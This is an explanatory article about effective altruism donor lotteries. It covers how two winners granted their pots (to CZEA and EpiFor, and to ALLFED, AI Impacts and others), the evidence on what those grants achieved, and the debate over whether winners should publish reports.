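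Two of the projects he named concern AI safety. One is the Human-aligned AI Summer School, which CZEA helped organise and which first ran in August 2018, when the grant was probably still funding salaries. Daniel Filan, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, spoke there to about 30 students, according to CHAI (2018). His subjects included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from what they do.

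The Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) had the idea for the school before the grant. It had planned an AI safety workshop for summer 2017, but had trouble finding an academic partner and turned to the CFAR workshops when that chance came up. In a draft plan for 2018, CZEA listed an AI safety summer school as probably its biggest research initiative, and wrote that it would depend on members' time and further funding. The grant helped with members' time. If the eight-month estimate is right, CZEA would have had no paid staff in August 2018 without it. But volunteers had already run two workshops of about the same size, so they might have managed a school as well.

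The other project, the AI Safety Research Program, owes less to the grant. It ran from October 2019 to March 2020, long after the year of salaries had ended. It accepted 20 of 44 applicants, who formed six teams to work on research problems, according to the program's *AISRP 2019*. Even without Telleen-Lawton, CZEA might have had paid staff from late 2018, though that assumes a delay of eight months, his minimum estimate. An AI Safety Camp held in Prague in October 2018 may also owe less to the grant. Under *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, somebody who knew the camp's finances wrote that the team had plenty of back-up options for funding, and hoped that CZEA would not have to cover a deficit.

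*CZEA Strategy and "Ultimate" Report*, a 2020 appeal for donations, lists all three among CZEA's past projects. It also lists the 2017 workshops and Effective Thesis, which steers students towards useful research topics. CZEA had started both before the grant, so the grant does not account for the group's whole record.

Some of this work has continued. In May 2026 Gajdova and three colleagues announced in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* that the sixth summer school would run for four days in Prague that July. Two of the colleagues, Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, were CZEA leaders whom Telleen-Lawton had named in 2020. The school's funder and organiser have changed. According to Longterm Wiki, the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, paid a different Czech organisation, Epistea, to run the fifth school for 120 participants. A local group, Effective Altruism Prague,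 was still holding discussion evenings in 2025.

Neither of Telleen-Lawton's grants went to an AI-risk organisation. CZEA was a general movement-building group that took a strong interest in AI, and EpiFor worked on the COVID-19 pandemic. EpiFor drew some effort away from AI safety, because its founder, Kulveit, gave up AI alignment work for a full year to respond to the pandemic. He had made that choice before Telleen-Lawton heard of the project.

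### What EpiFor did with its money

Jan Kulveit wrote in *What we tried* (2022) that he had recruited colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and "a bunch of friends from CZEA". The team that Telleen-Lawton supported in 2020 thus included people he had supported in 2018.

EpiFor published a dashboard that estimated actual infections in most countries, which could be ten or a hundred times the number of confirmed cases. More governments and other organisations asked for help than it could handle, and it turned away the health ministry of a country with over 100 million people. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling group run by the Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. This work was close to what Telleen-Lawton had hoped for, although Kulveit did not measure how much the advice changed any government's decisions.

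The best-documented result is a paper in *Science* with 19 authors, including Kulveit and Gavenčiak. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, compared 41 countries between January and May 2020. The countries had introduced different restrictions in different orders, which made it possible to estimate the effect of each one. In their model, each restriction cuts the reproduction number, the average number of people that one case infects, by some percentage:

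- limiting gatherings to 10 people: 42%
- closing schools and universities: 38%
- closing high-risk businesses such as bars and restaurants: 18%
- ordering people to stay at home, on top of everything else: 13%

The effects multiply. With no restrictions, the average reproduction number was 3.3. Applying the first three restrictions gives

3.3 × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.38) × (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.97

An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1, so some countries could perhaps have controlled the first wave without a stay-at-home order. The estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for stay-at-home orders runs from a 5% increase to a 31% reduction, and voluntary changes in behaviour may explain some of the effects. But the broad ranking held up when Brauner and colleagues varied their data and assumptions in 206 ways.

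Kulveit reported that the paper became one of the ten most discussed in the journal's history and that civil servants in several governments used it. A later paper by many of the same authors, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021), studied Europe's second wave.

It is unclear how much of this the $23,500 paid for. The modelling began in mid-March, about six weeks before Telleen-Lawton heard of EpiFor, so the grant did not start the research, though it may have made it faster or larger. Most of the authors had university posts. The authors used EpiFor's database of restrictions as one of two public sources for checking their own, and put a calculator on EpiFor's website. Kulveit's advice to the Czech government was mostly separate from EpiFor.

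The work for vaccine companies is easier to connect to the grant because it began afterwards. A vaccine trial needs enough infections among its participants to give a result, and companies must choose the sites months ahead. Good forecasts can therefore shorten a trial. EpiFor joined a modelling group for one large manufacturer, but the virus turned out to be common in so many places that the choice of site mattered little. Kulveit judged the benefit small, though he still thought the work had been an excellent opportunity given what was known at the time.

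Telleen-Lawton hoped to promote forecasting, with mixed results. In *How we failed*, Kulveit and Leech (2022) complained that academic reviewers often rejected forecasters' numbers. Reviewers also resisted a survey that asked people to compare, for example, two weeks of closed bars with two months of compulsory masks. The researchers had wanted to weigh the burden of each restriction against its benefit, but removed that analysis to get the paper published.

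Kulveit and Leech wrote that Telleen-Lawton's funding "made a lot of the work we did possible". They also thought EpiFor could have done much more with $100,000 to $500,000 in June 2020, when it wanted to forecast second waves about three months ahead. A large funder outside the movement offered money, but Oxford could not accept it in a form that would let EpiFor hire forecasters in time. The funder also could not quickly approve a charity to receive it. No effective altruist funder provided the money. This supports Telleen-Lawton's view that institutions were slow, but it also suggests the project's next stage needed more than his whole pot. EpiFor had ended by 2022.

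Almost all the evidence about the two grants comes from the giver and the recipients. Kulveit is the source for the eight-month estimate and for most of what is known about EpiFor's work. He was candid about failures, but he had a stake in how people judged both projects, and nobody independent appears to have evaluated either grant. The *Science* paper passed peer review, but its reviewers were assessing its claims about the virus, not what the lottery winner's money had added.

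### Finding projects through friends

Telleen-Lawton found CZEA through a teaching job and EpiFor through a colleague. Neither group knew he had money to give until he or a friend came across the group, and he thought not advertising was probably his biggest mistake. He believed that living and working among effective altruists in the Bay Area had made him much more likely to hear of projects before larger funders supported them. By 2020 he saw more opportunities for donors of his size than he had expected, though perhaps only for well-connected ones, and guessed that he could find at least one such opportunity a year.

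A commenter in Sweden doubted that the Bay Area was the best place to look, and had the impression that projects elsewhere found it harder to raise money because even the official funders relied on contacts. Another commenter pointed out that both of Telleen-Lawton's grants had gone to projects outside the Bay Area. But he heard about both projects through people he knew from his work, and a winner without those contacts would probably have funded something else.

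He ended the debrief by asking for more projects that had capable leaders, little risk of doing harm and some reason to prefer an individual donor, such as urgency. Six groups made their case in the comments, including AI Safety Support, AI Safety Camp, Effective Thesis and EpiFor, which was already raising its next round.

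## Reporting the decision in public

Under the terms in *Donor lottery details*, Christiano would grant the money at the winner's discretion and at any time, so Telleen-Lawton did not have to explain his choice. He still gave his reasons for supporting CZEA in the comments before he had sent the group any money, and then posted a recording of his last interview with it. In August 2020, after he had allocated the whole pot, he published *Donor Lottery Debrief*.

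After the comments about CZEA, an entrant asked him how many hours he had spent on the decision and how many advisers he had consulted. The entrant also asked whether CZEA was among the first options he thought of, and how many organisations he had seriously considered or interviewed. The entrant told him he could wait until he had allocated everything, and answer only if he thought it made sense to do so publicly.

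Telleen-Lawton left most of these questions unanswered. He wrote that a $5,050 gift would have taken him a couple of hours, but did not say how long the $45,650 took. He named a few people who had influenced him, but did not say how many he consulted or list the organisations he turned down. CZEA cannot have been among his first ideas, because he first came across it in October 2017, nine months after the draw.

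These gaps matter because much of the case for a lottery depends on research that only the winner does. Nobody can tell how much extra research the prize led to without knowing how many hours he spent, and because the groups he rejected aren't named, other donors may have to investigate them again.

Telleen-Lawton was more forthcoming about his mistakes. Aaron Gertler, who had entered the first lottery, announced in *EA Forum Prize* (Gertler, 2020) that the debrief had won that August's $500 first prize. He thought other donors could learn from Telleen-Lawton's poor investment of the money and his regret at not advertising it.

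### Adam Gleave's report on the second lottery

Gertler counted the debrief as only the second post in which a lottery winner described where they had given. *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) was the first, and explained how Adam Gleave had allocated the $100,000 pot of the second lottery. Its title makes the two lotteries easy to confuse, because the organisers drew the first lottery in January 2017. The second opened that December and had its draw in January 2018.

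Anyone who remembers a lottery winner's report on AI risk is probably thinking of this one. Gleave is an AI-safety researcher who runs his own research organisation, FAR AI, and some of his winnings went to groups that study AI risk, whereas neither of Telleen-Lawton's grants did. But AI was only part of what Gleave funded. According to Sempere (2021), in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, the money went to four organisations:

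- ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on feeding people after a global catastrophe
- AI Impacts, which researches how AI may develop
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies several kinds of catastrophe, including those that AI might cause
- Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which studied the welfare of animals in nature

Sempere thought the grant gave ALLFED in particular a substantial boost in money and status.

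Gleave wrote mainly for other donors, because several of the groups he supported still needed a lot more money. He also expected the report to interest people considering working for one of the organisations he had reviewed.

Gleave spent about 45 hours on the process. An entrant in the following lottery cited this figure in *Should donor lottery winners write reports?*. At $50 an hour, his time was worth $2,250, so the research had to make the $100,000 only about 2.3% more effective to pay for itself. He allocated roughly $2,200 per hour of work, so he probably did not examine each dollar much more closely than Open Philanthropy did.

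The report won third prize, worth $250, after a runoff between three tied posts. In *EA Forum Prize*, Gertler (2018) praised Gleave for describing his philosophical background and his search, which made the limits of his analysis clear. Gertler also liked that Gleave had published the measures he planned to use to judge the grants, since this made a follow-up possible.

| | Telleen-Lawton | Gleave |
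|---|---|---|
| Pot | $45,650 | $100,000 |
| Draw | January 2017 | January 2018 |
| Full account | August 2020 | November 2018 |
| Research time | Not published | About 45 hours |
| Recipients | CZEA, EpiFor | ALLFED, AI Impacts, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Wild-Animal Suffering Research |
| Results | His own estimates, in the debrief | Measures proposed in advance |

Gleave published about ten months after his draw, before his grants could have achieved much. Telleen-Lawton took more than three and a half years, by which time he could report results for CZEA. But he had not said in advance what would count as success, beyond a few expectations of the new staff.

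### What became of Gleave's measures

Gleave appears not to have published a follow-up. The closest thing to one is Sempere's assessment, which does not apply Gleave's measures. Sempere invented a unit, the quality-adjusted research paper, in which a particularly valuable paper scores 1, a fairly valuable one 0.1 and an excellent blog post 0.01. He made three estimates, each an 80% interval:

- the grants themselves: 0.5 to 4
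- the difference it made that Gleave won rather than another entrant: −0.05 to 0.5
- the report on its own: 0.05 to 0.25

Sempere called these very speculative and advised readers not to take them too seriously. For the grants, he assumed that a new researcher would cost $20,000 to $40,000 a year and produce 0.01 to 0.05 units a month. On those figures, $100,000 pays for between 2.5 and 5 years of work:

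- low end: 2.5 × 12 × 0.01 = 0.3
- high end: 5 × 12 × 0.05 = 3

Sempere also wanted to divide the credit between the funder and the recipients, which would lower both numbers. His published range is higher, so he presumably added a lot for the boost to ALLFED's status.

The assumed output may also be too high. In assessing another post, Sempere calculated that an established AI-safety organisation produced only 0.002 to 0.015 units per person each month. At that rate, Gleave's $100,000 would have produced 0.06 to 0.9 units. Sempere guessed that ALLFED might have been about five times as productive while it was starting to grow.

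His second estimate concerns whether it matters who wins. He recognised several of the other entrants and thought them intelligent and savvy, so at first he would not have paid much for Gleave to win again. He then learned that Gleave had become a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (February 2020 to January 2022), and took this as a sign that Gleave might be especially good at choosing grants.

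Sempere found it hard to see how the report could have done harm. One reader disagreed, since people who gave to ALLFED or worked there because of the report might otherwise have done something better, but was positive about ALLFED and thought overall harm unlikely. If Sempere's ranges are roughly right, writing the report may have done about as much good as Gleave winning instead of somebody else.

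### What a medium-sized donor can add

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, won a $500,000 pot in January 2019. He modelled his approach on Gleave's but judged that he had not reached the same standard. In *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020), he asked what donors who give between $100,000 and $1 million a year are best placed to do.

One answer is to look closely at a very young organisation and fund its early work, and Gleave gave his ALLFED grant as an example. His first attempts at this were disappointing. He found it hard to judge movement-building groups, largely because he lived far from the Bay Area and London and did not know the people involved. Telleen-Lawton, who lived in the Bay Area, had also concluded that contacts mattered.

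Rheingans-Yoo therefore suggested that a medium-sized donor could also study an organisation that others already support, and look for one thing they have missed. Suppose an organisation's effectiveness is the product of ten features:

E = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₁₀

Other donors have evaluated some of these features, guessed the rest, and funded the organisation up to the point where its next project looks slightly worse than the alternatives. If they estimate the tenth feature at 1.0 and a new donor has good evidence that it is 1.2, the next project is 20% better than they think. The new donor can work this out without knowing anything about the other nine.

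The method fails if too many people use it, because somebody has to do the full evaluations. Rheingans-Yoo guessed that it could safely guide perhaps 20% of the money. The method also gives donors a good reason to publish an overlooked fact they have found, since other donors can combine it with what they already know.

### Whether winners should write reports

Before the second draw, a commenter on Deere's announcement asked whether future winners would have to explain their decisions as Telleen-Lawton had. Gleave's report then seemed to raise the standard. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* expresses admiration for the report but also reluctance to write one like it. Its author entered the lottery anyway, but worried that others would stay out. One reader admitted becoming nervous about entering because "then I'd have to do all the work that Adam did".

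The author built a rough model to see whether this was a serious problem. It assumed that winners choose more carefully if they know they will have to write a report, and that other small donors give better after reading it. The harm it counted was that some people give directly when a lottery would have been more efficient. The estimated benefits were about 300 times the harm, and they exceeded it even without the effect on other donors.

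The author acknowledged that the model depended on a very rough guess at how much small donors in effective altruism give in total, and that it ignored the possibility that reports would slow the lottery's growth, which might be the largest effect.

Denise Melchin, a judge for the prize that Gleave's report won, raised a different problem, that readers may trust lottery winners too much. People tend to give extra weight to the reasoning of someone who donates a large sum. This is usually sensible, because such donors often have long experience, but a lottery winner may have none.

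An example with invented numbers shows why this was so damaging to the model. Suppose a report makes the winner's $100,000 go 5% further, a gain of $5,000. It also improves $3 million of other people's giving by 1%, a gain of $30,000, and deters $10,000 of entries that would each have gained 10%, a loss of $1,000. The gains are 35 times the loss. But if readers follow the winner's mistakes and their giving becomes 1% worse instead, the net result is a loss of $26,000. Most of the value comes from the effect on other donors, and Melchin had questioned whether that effect was good.

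The author replied that people would probably discount a winner's views at least a little, and that a winner might make different mistakes from the large funders, which would make the extra opinion more useful. Even so, the author added a note to the post saying they were now "pretty uncertain" whether reports were good.

### Grants that are hard to defend

Another commenter thought reports in Gleave's style probably did more harm than good, because a winner who expects to defend the decision in public may avoid new, small and risky projects. Large institutions already prefer big grants and established people, while a lottery winner is free to support such projects, perhaps based on knowledge that is hard to share. The commenter guessed that winners could do 2 to 10 times as much good this way as by funding projects that institutions would also support.

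The commenter admired Gleave's work, which seemed about as rigorous as an established funder's, and objected only to requiring other winners to match it. The commenter would have accepted a short statement that a winner was giving for personal reasons that were hard to explain.

Somebody replied that reports also prevent careless grants. The reply divided grants into those a winner can justify publicly, those a winner can justify only privately, and those nobody could justify. Having to write a report moves some winners away from the private ones, but it also makes others drop the unjustifiable ones. Whether this is good overall depends on the proportions. Let a publicly justifiable grant be worth 1, a privately justifiable one m, and an unjustifiable one nothing. If a share b of the winners who would change their grants had a good private reason, then going without reports is better when

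b × m > 1

More than half of these winners need a good private reason if private grants are worth twice as much, and more than 10% do if they are worth ten times as much. The person replying also thought that well-funded failures could damage reputations. If an unjustifiable grant does as much harm as a public one does good, the condition becomes b > 2/(m + 1), and the thresholds rise to about 67% and 18%.

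They disagreed about how many winners have such reasons. The person replying doubted that the typical entrant had the contacts to hear of promising new projects, or any useful private information. The original commenter answered that trust mattered more than private information. Since everyone knows and trusts slightly different people, the commenter thought a typical winner probably had one or two such opportunities, and said it would be easy to list a dozen.

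Commenters also disagreed about whether it would matter if people who dislike writing reports stayed out. One thought it might be a good thing. Others pointed out that some people who are good at choosing grants are too busy to write, or find public scrutiny stressful. Because the pot was fixed by then, an entrant who would never write a report did not reduce the chance that somebody else would win and write one.

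### The two winners' choices

Telleen-Lawton's grants went to small, new projects that he knew through personal contacts, the kind of projects that the critic of reports wanted to protect. Yet he explained the CZEA grant publicly in a few paragraphs.

The EpiFor grant shows more clearly how expecting thorough research could do harm. If Telleen-Lawton had felt obliged to spend 45 hours comparing EpiFor with other projects first, he might have lost a week early in the pandemic. He explained the grant in August, about three months after committing the money, so the explanation did not delay it.

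Gleave's choice of ALLFED counts against the claim that a public report rules out grants to young organisations. According to Rheingans-Yoo, Gleave evaluated it from scratch, without relying on an existing consensus. But Gleave set his own standard, and a winner who felt pressure to match it might have been more cautious. Neither case offers much evidence about careless grants. A report written afterwards could not have prevented Telleen-Lawton's investment mistake, though it could warn the next winner.

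### How many winners published

Telleen-Lawton, Gleave and Rheingans-Yoo, the first three entrants to win a lottery, all published accounts of their grants. No entrant won the smaller of the two pots in January 2019, which went to the backstop. The critic who argued in February 2025 that lotteries were not worth the effort observed that no winner had published a write-up since the 2018–19 lottery.

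Later winners said a little in public about their decisions. In *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?*, Patrick, who won a $500,000 pot in the 2020–21 lottery, described the main options and asked for the community's views through a short survey. This gave people a chance to influence the decision before it was final. It also publicized that there was money to give, which Telleen-Lawton regretted not having done. Another winner mentioned in a forum comment that they had recommended $50,000 for Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities.

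Winners never had to write a report. A commenter under Rheingans-Yoo's report reminded readers of this after hearing that some people hesitated to enter because they did not want to write one. Giving What We Can later encouraged winners to write up their decisions, but published their recommended grants whether or not they did. If the prospect of writing a report had kept many people out, entries might have grown once winners stopped writing them. The last draw attracted only 21 donors, but too much else had changed by then to tell whether reports had deterred people.
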